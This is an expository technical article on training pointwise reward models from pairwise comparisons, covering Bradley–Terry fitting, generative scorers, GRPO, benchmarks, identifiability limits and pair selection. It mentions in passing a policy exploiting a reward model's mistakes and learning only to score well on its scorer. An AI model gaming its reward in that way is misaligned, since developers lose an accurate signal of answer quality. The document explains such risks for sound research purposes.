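# Training pointwise reward models from pairwise preference data

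## What a pointwise reward model is and why it is trained from comparisons

A reward model is a program, usually a large language model, that scores another language model's answers. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. Because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, developers collect people's judgments of example answers, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human judgments while training the language model. A pointwise reward model scores each answer without taking any other answer as input.

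*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the procedure that most later work modifies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the last step, the language model being trained, called the policy, answered further prompts. The reward model gave each answer a numerical score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limited how far the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

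The last step requires a number for every answer the policy writes, but the contractors had only ranked answers. A pointwise reward model must therefore learn from these rankings to give each answer a number.

### Comparisons and absolute ratings

Suppose the prompt "Why does ice float?" has two answers. Answer A reads "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it." Answer B reads "Ice floats because it is cold." An annotator making a comparison reads both and marks A as better, so A becomes the chosen answer and B the rejected one. An annotator giving an absolute rating reads A alone and might give it 4 out of 5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a typical wording for such a scale, in which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means acceptable but unremarkable, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful.

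Many annotation forms for comparisons use a scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", coded 1 to 5. The number records preference strength, which is how much better the chosen answer is than the other, but not whether either answer is good. As Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong, in which case the annotator picks the less wrong one.

Most developers train on comparisons and use ratings, if they collect any, for other purposes. OpenAI's contractors also rated answers from 1 to 7, but OpenAI used those ratings to evaluate its models. The usual reason for training on comparisons is cost. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes scores for individual answers as more expensive to obtain at scale than preferences between two answers.

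Reward models are sometimes trained from comparisons even when ratings are available. Ratings convert easily into pairs, for instance by matching the best-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) lists several methods that do this deliberately. Some of the experiments it reviews found a benefit, in mathematical reasoning and in ranking speech recordings by quality. In an older test on Atari games, neither kind of training was consistently better. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares image reward models trained both ways and reports better pictures from the one trained on absolute scores. The case for comparisons is therefore partly practical, and whether they also produce better reward models is unsettled.

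### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard bridge from comparisons to individual scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and treats an annotator's choice as a noisy reflection of two such scores:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

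Suppose that, of the two answers about ice, A scores 7 and the other scores 5. The gap is 2, and $\sigma(2) = 1/(1 + 0.135) \approx 0.88$, so the model predicts that annotators will pick A about 88 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

Developers fit the scores by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is $-\log 0.88 \approx 0.13$, and training changes the scores only slightly. If the annotator picked B, the loss is $-\log 0.12 \approx 2.13$, and training raises B's score and lowers A's, with a gradient about seven times as large as in the first case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

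In this formula, an answer has the same score whichever answer it is compared with. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) identifies this independence as the assumption that makes pointwise scoring possible. The assumption fails if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No three scores can reproduce those choices, because scoring A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

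The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 107 and 105 also give 0.88. Scores learned this way have no natural zero, so OpenAI had to set one. Before reinforcement learning, it shifted all rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted preference, so a 7 on a question about ice and a 7 on a question about tax law don't necessarily indicate equal quality.

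### Pairs in training, single answers in use

A scalar reward model applies the formula directly. Developers replace the layer of a language model that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a public dataset of human preferences, builds its scalar models this way on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with a variant of the Bradley–Terry loss. During training, the model processes the chosen and rejected answers separately, and the loss compares their two numbers. After training, the model can score a single answer on its own.

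Because each answer has its own score, learning from a ranking of many answers also takes little compute. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, but the reward model had to process each answer only once.

Researchers have long trained reward models on pairs and used them to score single items. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the agent then trained on a reward function fitted to their choices. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system that does the same. Its developers trained a pointwise Bradley–Terry model and a separate pairwise model, both starting from Llama 3.1 70B. They used the pointwise scores to guide reinforcement learning and both models for evaluation, which helps detect a policy that has only learned to score well on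 the model it was trained against.

### What changes when the score is text

A generative reward model writes an evaluation in words and then a score. A reader can check its reasons, and the model can work through a problem before giving a score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) improves results by sampling several evaluations of the same answer and combining their scores. Scalar models mostly can't benefit from this because they return the same number every time. One drawback of generative models is that the written score is usually on a coarse scale, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10, so two answers can easily tie. Another is that success depends on the base model. The HelpSteer3 team could not get a generative reward model to work from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and succeeded only after switching to a related model that already reasoned before answering.

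Absolute ratings would make training simple because the developer could teach the model to reproduce the human score, but comparisons alone provide no such score. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (*PaTaRM*, 2025) and Song and colleagues start from nearly the same question: can a generative model learn to score single answers when all its labels are preferences between two answers?

The Bradley–Terry loss cannot be used unchanged to train a generative reward model, because the optimiser needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, the model's internal numerical settings. In a scalar model, the reward is a smooth function of the weights. A small change in the weights moves a score from 7.00 to 7.01, and the optimiser uses the derivative to find which changes reduce the loss. A generative model writes its score as text, drawing words at random from probabilities set by the weights.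 A small change in the weights makes the word "7" slightly more or less likely but does not turn a written 7 into a 7.01, so the loss cannot be differentiated through the written score.

Random drawing has another consequence. The same answer may receive a 7 in one judgment rollout, meaning one sampled evaluation with its score, and a 5 in the next. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) stresses that classical Bradley–Terry models assume one fixed score per answer. Song and colleagues replace the fixed scores with random draws $s$ and average over them:

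$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\right]$$

If the chosen answer scores 7 in half of its rollouts and 5 in the other half, while the rejected answer always scores 5, the preference probability is the average of 0.88 and 0.50, or 0.69. Fixed scores of 6 and 5 would give 0.73. In this case, the variation in scores lowers the predicted preference even though the average scores are the same.

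Using the model's probabilities to compute the score partly solves the problem of the missing derivative. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, the model first writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to "Yes" as the answer to a question such as "Is this response good?" That probability varies smoothly with the weights, but the reasoning before it is still sampled randomly.

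The more common solution is to train the reward model itself with reinforcement learning. The trainer samples many evaluations, rewards each according to whether its score fits the known preference, and makes the well-rewarded evaluations more likely. *J1* (2025) trains its pointwise model this way and calls this distant supervision, because the labels specify which answer should score higher but not what the score should be.

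### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is the usual algorithm both for training generative reward models and for training a policy with the finished scores. For one prompt the model in training writes a group of $G$ outputs, each output earns a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

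$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Four outputs with rewards of 7, 6, 6 and 5 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every word of an output receives that output's advantage, and the update makes words with positive advantages more likely and words with negative ones less likely. A limit on each update and a penalty for moving away from a reference model keep the changes small. PPO, the older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an additional large model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory. Adding 100 to every reward changes neither the advantages nor the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that GRPO is well suited to reward models trained on comparisons. If all outputs in a group earn the same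 reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal. The outputs are answers when GRPO trains a policy and judgment rollouts when it trains a generative reward model.

### Three designs and what a ranking costs

The main alternative to pointwise scoring is a pairwise judge. The judge in *J1* reads an instruction and two answers, writes out its reasoning, and then names the better answer. Its training data has the same form as its task, and it can compare the two answers directly, which helps when they differ only slightly. The three designs compare as follows, where $N$ is the number of answers to rank and one call is one run of the model.

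| | Scalar reward model | Pairwise judge | Pointwise generative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Comparisons | Comparisons | Absolute ratings in earlier work, comparisons in the newer methods |
| Input | Prompt and one answer | Prompt and two answers | Prompt and one answer |
| Output | A number | Usually an evaluation, then a verdict | An evaluation, then a score |
| Calls to rank $N$ answers | $N$ | $N(N-1)/2$ for all pairs | $N$, times the rollouts per answer |
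| Calls for 100 answers | 100 | 4,950 | 100 with one rollout each |

The lay summary of *IRPM* uses the same example of 100 answers. A policy in training rarely generates that many for one prompt, but even with smaller groups, comparing every pair takes far more evaluations than scoring each answer once. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, which would require 2,016 pairwise comparisons or 64 single scores for every question in the training run.

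The number of calls understates the compute that generative models need. A scalar model needs one pass over the text, whereas a generative model may write hundreds of words per call, so 100 generative calls take far more compute than 100 scalar ones. Taking eight rollouts per answer to make the score more stable raises the count to 800, which is still well below the 4,950 calls needed to compare every pair.

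Pairwise judges do not have to compare every pair of answers. Song and colleagues cite a knockout tournament, which needs roughly $N \log N$ comparisons, and a method that compares every answer with one randomly selected reference, which needs about $N$. They object that nobody has specified how much accuracy these shortcuts lose. Their argument for pointwise scoring assumes that every pair is compared, so it would be weaker against a shortcut that loses little accuracy.

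A pairwise judge is also awkward to use in RLHF. It cannot assess an answer on its own, which rules out uses such as discarding every answer below a fixed threshold. The algorithm also needs a separate reward for each answer, and Jian and colleagues argue that converting pairwise verdicts into these rewards adds approximation errors and makes training less stable. In addition, a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, and *Think Before You Score* (2026), a work on reward models for image generation, warns that such verdicts would give the policy contradictory rewards. Running each pair in both orders exposes the problem but doubles the number of calls to 9,900.

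Listwise models read a whole set of answers at once and rank or score them. An answer's score can change when the other answers in the set change, so scores from different sets may not be comparable.

### The benchmarks

Researchers mostly test all these models on pairs of answers for which they already know the better one. A pointwise model scores each answer separately and is correct on a pair if the better answer gets the higher score, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

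- **RewardBench.** Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled about 3,000 such pairs covering ordinary chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning.
- **RM-Bench.** Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, test whether a model notices small errors and resists attractive style, with a "hard" score for cases in which the wrong answer is the longer or better formatted one.
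- **JudgeBench.** Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, offer 350 pairs on difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with one objectively correct answer; pairwise judges see every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as errors.
- **PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations).** Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, combine 16,038 human votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts that have 32 answers each, all checked for correctness.

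In one example of this difficulty from RM-Bench, a scalar model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. On the hard cases, even a leading reward model of 2024 reached only 46.6% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

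High benchmark accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. Frick and colleagues trained language models with several different reward models and had the public judge the results. Among the strongest reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. RewardBench has also become easy for current systems. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor, on which scores are about 20 points lower on average.

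Pairwise accuracy measures only whether a model scores the better answer higher. A model that scored every good answer 4.48 and every bad one 4.47 would have perfect accuracy, but its scores would be useless as ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Ties earn no credit on RewardBench because the chosen answer must score strictly higher, a rule that most penalizes generative models that write whole-number scores.

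## Deciding whether comparisons carry enough information for the job

Whether comparisons are enough depends on how the developer will use the scores. To pick the better of two answers, the developer needs only their order. Discarding every answer below a fixed score works only if that score means the same thing for every prompt, and labels that compare answers to a single prompt don't ensure this.

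### What the labels leave open

The scores for each prompt $x$ can shift by a separate constant $C(x)$, as noted earlier, because the constant drops out of the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator picks the chosen answer $y_c$ over the rejected answer $y_r$:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_c)+C(x)]-[r(x,y_r)+C(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Collecting more of these pairs doesn't help, because both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the constant always cancels.

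A reward that depends only on the order of scores leaves even more about them undetermined. In one version of IRPM, Song and colleagues reward a judgment rollout for the chosen answer by the share of the rejected answer's rollouts that it outscores. Any strictly increasing transformation $h$ of the scores preserves this reward, because $h(a) > h(b)$ exactly when $a > b$. Scores of 7 and 5 therefore get the same reward as scores of 10 and 1. Such a transformation can change a reward based on averages. A rollout scoring 6 beats the average of 5, 5 and 7, but if the transformation raises the 7 to 10 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the average rises to 6.67 and 6 falls below it.

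Suppose one scorer gives scores of 7 and 5 to the two answers about ice, and another gives them 3 and 1. The gap is the same, so both scorers get the same Bradley–Terry loss and the same order-only reward, and no comparison between the two answers can show which scorer has the right level. The level matters if a developer discards every answer below 6, because the first scorer would keep answer A and the second would discard both.

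A generative reward model won't give scores like 107 and 105, because its instructions restrict it to a scale such as 1 to 10. Within that range, the level of its scores depends on the wording of the scale and on tendencies the model acquired before reward training. Those tendencies can be poor. *AffectOmni* (2026), on reasoning about emotion in images, warns that language models' absolute scores drift and cluster, so that reasoning of different quality gets similar scores. Reward training can then shift the level further, as a later section on stability discusses.

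Even so, training on pairs alone can produce scores whose absolute level is usable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to read one answer and assign a probability to each whole-number score from 1 to 9, without writing an evaluation. Training maximises the probability that a score drawn for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer, so it uses only the order of the two answers. On 100 clearly good and 100 clearly poor answers selected by experts, the 32-billion-parameter version generally scored the good ones above 5 and the poor ones below 5.

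A likely reason is that this objective pushes chosen answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. Because a single network scores the answers to every prompt, an answer that resembles many chosen answers gets a high score. If that is right, a 5 marks an answer that would win about half of its comparisons in the training data, and the quality it represents would shift if those data contained better or worse answers. The test also used only clear cases, so it provides little evidence about mediocre answers.

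The same researchers then labelled training answers as good, normal or bad and trained on these labels too. Scores for the good test answers moved to between 7 and 9, and those for the poor ones to between 1 and 3. Calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The average result on four reward-model benchmarks barely changed, from 74.2% without the labels to 73.9% with them, because benchmarks that test ranking barely measure improvements in the level of the scores.

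### Which uses need a common level

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), data suffice for an application if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that application. The table applies this general test to common uses. The middle column covers adding a separate constant to the reward for each prompt, and the last column covers any change that keeps the order of the answers within each prompt.

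| Use of the scores | Separate constant for each prompt | Any order-preserving change within each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of N answers to a prompt | No effect | No effect |
| Training a policy with GRPO | No effect | Changes the updates |
| Ranking answers to a prompt by the sum of two rewards | No effect | Can change the ranking |
| Passing answers above a fixed threshold | Changes which answers pass | Changes which answers pass |
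| Selecting the best answers from many prompts | Changes the selection | Changes the selection |
| Comparing two policies' average scores, same scorer and prompts | No effect on the difference | Can change the difference |
| Comparing average scores when the prompts change | Changes the difference | Changes the difference |

Best-of-N selection, in which a developer samples N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, requires the least information from comparisons. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that many uses need only scores that put answers in the correct order. In their view, the Bradley–Terry model solves a harder problem than necessary because it is also fitted to predict how often annotators will choose each answer. As a simpler alternative, they propose training an ordinary classifier to label individual answers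 as chosen or rejected, then using its output as the score.

Their condition requires the right order for any two answers, including answers to different prompts. Comparisons within prompts test only part of that, so Sun and colleagues propose asking annotators to compare answers across prompts as well. They argue that answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so annotators make fewer mistakes when comparing them. In their simplified model, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly at one level of variance in quality and 84.3% when that variance is ten times as large.

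Comparisons across prompts would also set the reward levels of different prompts relative to each other, because $C(x_1)$ and $C(x_2)$ would no longer cancel. The weak point is the assumption that annotators can compare an explanation of ice with an answer about tax law as reliably as they can compare two explanations of ice with the same gap in quality.

For training a policy, the constant is harmless. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under that penalty is

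$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding $C(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $\exp(C(x)/\beta)$, so the policy stays the same. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group average.

GRPO, however, depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. In the earlier example, rewards of 7, 6, 6 and 5 gave advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If an order-preserving change turns the 7 into a 10, the advantages become 1.69, −0.39, −0.39 and −0.91. Training now makes the two middle answers less likely, although their advantages were previously zero. Correct order is therefore enough for selecting an answer, but this holds only loosely for training a policy.

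### Adding rewards and selecting across prompts

Adding two rewards for the same answer works even if each reward has its own additive constant, but an excellent score on one property can offset a poor score on the other. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare an answer that beats a reference answer 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The Bradley–Terry scores relative to the reference are 2.20 + 2.20 for the first answer and −0.20 + 4.60 for the second, so both sums are about 4.4.

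To favour answers that are both helpful and harmless, Wang and colleagues replace each score with $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference. Training then favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. Because the transformation is not linear, a constant added to all of a prompt's scores would distort the result, so they subtract the reference's score for the same prompt to remove it. They used a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness and the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of sampled answers for helpfulness. The resulting scores have a zero point, but they are comparable across prompts only to the extent that the references are equally good.

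Selecting data from many prompts is more sensitive to shifts in one prompt's scores. Suppose a developer keeps the two highest-scoring of four answers, where the answers about ice score 7 and 5 and those about tax law score 6 and 4. The developer keeps one answer from each prompt. If both ice scores fall by 4, the developer keeps only the answers about tax law, although the ranking within each prompt does not change. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the quality of the answers that the model selects across prompts.

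*Poolwise* examines two interventions. The first subtracts from each score the average score of separately generated reference answers to the same prompt. This removes arbitrary offsets between prompts, but it also removes real differences in quality. If every answer to a hard question is poor, the least bad one can get the same score as an excellent answer to an easy question. The second intervention adds average ratings as a training target. It compares training with correct ratings, shuffled ratings and no ratings, to separate the effect of the information in the ratings from any side effect of having an extra target.

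Other recent work either gives up a shared scale or takes one from absolute labels. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, fits Bradley–Terry scores separately for each task and standardises them, so they only show how an attempt compares with others at the same task. *WildReward* (2026) instead learns graded scores from users' reactions in real conversations. Its test uses 948 conversations with positive or negative user feedback and measures how often a positive case outscores a negative one from a different conversation. *WildReward* did better on this test than conventional reward models, but it had an advantage because its training labels also came from user feedback.

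*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step when reward scores will be used with thresholds. This step converts each score into the probability that an answer is correct. Its examples are safety gating, which blocks doubtful answers, and routing, which sends a question to a suitable model. Fitting the calibration step requires some answers that people have judged individually, so a developer who trains on comparisons may still need a small set of absolute labels.

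A developer can track average quality over time without putting different prompts' scores on a common level, as long as the scorer and the prompts stay fixed, because each prompt's constant appears in both averages and cancels out. If users start asking different questions, or the developer retrains the scorer, a rise in the average from 6.1 to 6.8 may come entirely from a change in the constants.

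### Circular preferences and unstated criteria

Annotators' combined preferences can be circular even when each annotator is consistent, and no set of single scores can reproduce circular preferences. Suppose three annotators rank answers A, B and C as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of 0.69 to predict a two-thirds majority. The three gaps around the circle would then add up to 2.08, but $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A)$ is always zero. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work for the related point that, with such preferences, maximising a fitted score can be a different goal from producing the answers people prefer.

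Absolute ratings don't solve this problem, since they also place the answers on a single scale. A pairwise judge can represent the circle, but GRPO still needs one reward per answer, and each answer's average win rate in this example is one half. Avoiding the problem would take a different training goal. Rafailov and colleagues mention one from the theory of learning from comparisons, which is to find a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. Choosing A, B and C with equal probability achieves this goal here. Most preference datasets have too few answers per prompt to measure how common such circles are, since finding one takes at least three.

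Every pair also loses information in a more ordinary way. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a pairwise label collapses all criteria into one comparison and does not show which aspects of an answer are right or wrong. The better answer about ice is correct, longer and more detailed, and any of these qualities could explain the label.

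A reward model has to resolve such cases using patterns across the dataset. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if most chosen answers happen to be detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. A generative reward model writes down its reasons, but if its training reward depends only on the final scores, a correct ranking earns the same reward even when the reasoning is wrong. Labels for each criterion would remove the ambiguity, but they add a cost, which a later section discusses.

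### The argument that comparisons cannot identify the best policy

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can lead to a policy far worse than the best one available. They assume that a language model leaves pretraining with a set of strategies for answering, and that later training only changes which strategy it applies to which query. The model cannot recognise the ideal strategy for each query, so it must apply the same strategy to many queries. The best choice then depends on how much better or worse each strategy does on each query, but comparisons show only which strategy does better.

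The following numbers fit an example that they give in general form.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Strategy C has the highest total but is not the best on any query. Zhao and colleagues cite a result that standard RLHF amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that here gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. Strategy A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training favours A.

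A different rule could pick C, but it would fail in other cases. If C's values were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, every comparison in the table would stay the same, yet A would now be the right choice. No algorithm given only the comparisons can be right in both cases. Zhao and colleagues extend this to any pretrained model and any training algorithm. They show that there is always a goal for which the best achievable policy is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies.

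*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter proof. Two developers could agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. For example, one may care most about removing a dangerous medical error, and the other about improving the style of two other answers. Their comparison data would be identical, so any algorithm would give both the same policy, even when they want different ones.

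Whitfill and Slocum also establish exactly what a reward function must get right. Two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The constant $b(x)$ may differ between prompts, but the multiplier $a$ must be the same for all of them. Training a policy therefore requires reward gaps that are comparable across prompts, but not an absolute reward level. For example, correcting a medical error should raise the reward more than fixing a comma does.

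Standard GRPO discards part of this information even when the reward model supplies it, because it divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards within its group. Two answers scoring 9 and 1 get advantages of 1 and −1, and so do two answers scoring 6.1 and 6.0. Better labels would not help a policy learn which prompts matter more unless the developer also changed this normalization.

Disagreement among annotators offers a partial way around the impossibility result. If 88 of 100 annotators choose A over B and the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right, the reward gap between the two answers must be about 2. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons with this kind of noise contain more information than error-free ones, which reveal only order. These conditions rarely hold in practice. Whitfill and Slocum note that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of answers.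 Near-unanimous choices also don't show how much worse the rejected answer is, since almost everyone will reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice. Zhao and colleagues add that their impossibility result still holds under a different formula linking noise to value.

Two things limit how far the result applies to real reward models. First, it assumes that the policy can't recognise which strategy suits each query. If it could, it could use A on the first two queries and B on the third, and order would be enough. Second, the theorems guarantee only that some bad case exists for every algorithm. A pretrained model's rough knowledge of how serious a medical error is could still supply what the labels lack. The scorer trained on pairs alone separated good from poor answers around 5, which suggests that this happens to some degree.

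The experiments support a milder version of the claim. Zhao and colleagues took 50 reasoning questions with two correct answers each, one of which included backtracking, where the model goes back to check or revise its reasoning. A language model acting as the annotator preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This fits the example, with backtracking as the strategy that works better overall but loses individual comparisons. But the annotator was simulated, and the researchers did not train a policy on its choices. Telling annotators not to penalise backtracking might also remove much of the effect.

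To measure the strength of preference that plain comparisons leave out, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. In one experiment, people also stated which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured a model at least as good as the other in 90% of 401 cases. Direct preference optimization, a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains the policy on plain comparisons without a separate reward model, did so in 83%. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real data, the version trained on amounts won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on a public benchmark, against 3.8% for the version trained on choices.

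Annotators gave these amounts by comparing two answers and adding how much the difference mattered, not by rating each answer on an absolute scale. They reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. Whitfill and Slocum argue against ordinary rating scales for this purpose, because a 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a 1. Not every pair needs such a label. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a small number of questions about the size of preferences is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. This number grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest that, in practice, annotators could flag especially poor answers or state the strength of some of their preferences.

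## Preparing the pairs and the starting model

Preference datasets contain wrong labels, misleading patterns and many pairs that are too easy or too hard to teach a model much. Developers therefore select their pairs before reinforcement learning. Some also add a warm-up, a short stage of supervised training on examples of written evaluations. The three main recipes select pairs in different ways, but all use 21,000 to 22,000 for reinforcement learning.

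| | PaTaRM | IRPM | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pairs | Public collections, partly machine-written | Human comparisons | Synthetic pairs |
| Selection | Pairs of middling difficulty | Strong preferences, shorter inputs | Worse answers made on purpose |
| Pairs for reinforcement learning | 20,853 | About 21,000 | 22,000 |
| Warm-up | 17,817 pairs | None | None |
| Starting models | Qwen3 (8B, 14B) | Qwen3 (8B, 14B, 32B), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

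### Where the pairs come from

Most of PaTaRM's pairs come from a public collection of 80,000, and the rest cover code and mathematics. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) assembled the collection from about 378,000 pairs in seven datasets. The Magpie datasets, which language models had written, supplied 93% of those pairs, so the paper cut them heavily to keep them from dominating the others. From HelpSteer2, another of the seven, it took only pairs in which the chosen answer had a higher helpfulness score than the rejected one. Some of the collection's pairs therefore began as absolute ratings, although PaTaRM uses only which answer scored higher.

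Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *RM-R1*, a work on training pairwise judges, that in one Magpie source, about 30% of the collection, a certain token appeared only in the rejected answers. A model could spot those answers by looking for the token, without learning anything about quality. Checking the labels for mistakes would not reveal the problem, because every label could be correct. Jian and colleagues followed *RM-R1* in discarding this source, which left 73,381 pairs.

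*J1* avoids annotation by making one answer worse on purpose. For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, a language model alters the instruction and answers the altered version. That answer becomes the rejected answer to the original prompt. For example, if "Why does ice float?" becomes "Why does ice melt?", an accurate answer about melting doesn't answer the original question. Another 5,000 pairs use problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and their rejected answers are sampled solutions that reach the wrong result.

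This method takes little effort, but a small alteration may produce an answer that is just as good as the chosen one. A model trained on these pairs also mostly learns to notice answers that are wrong or miss the question, and learns less about matters of taste such as tone. *J1* presents its results as evidence for the quality of its synthetic data. On PPE, its 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge scored 69.6%, against 62.2% for a model trained on 237,000 pairs. The two models also differ in size, starting model and training method, so the gap can't be attributed to the data. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained on the same synthetic pairs, so a comparison with it tests only the training method.

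### Selecting pairs by difficulty

To select pairs for reinforcement learning, Jian and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, judge each pair eight times. They kept a pair if between one and six of the eight judgments were correct, which left 20,853 pairs, or 28% of the total.

The reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose outputs all earn the same reward. Suppose that each of $G$ outputs is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that the reward depends only on correctness. The probability that the group contains both correct and incorrect outputs is then

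$$P(\text{mixed group}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

*ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the probability that a group of eight judgments is mixed, meaning that it contains both correct and incorrect ones. This probability is 99.2% when the model's chance $p$ of judging the pair correctly is one half, but only 33.7% when $p$ is 5% or 95%. A pair that the model always or never judges correctly gives no mixed groups. *DRIFT* (2026) recommends concentrating training on problems with success rates from 20% to 80%, where at least 83.2% of groups are mixed.

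The formula applies directly to a pairwise judge, since each verdict is either right or wrong. A pointwise model produces a separate group of rollouts for each answer, but the same problem arises. If every rollout for the chosen answer scores above the mean score of the rejected answer's rollouts, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same value.

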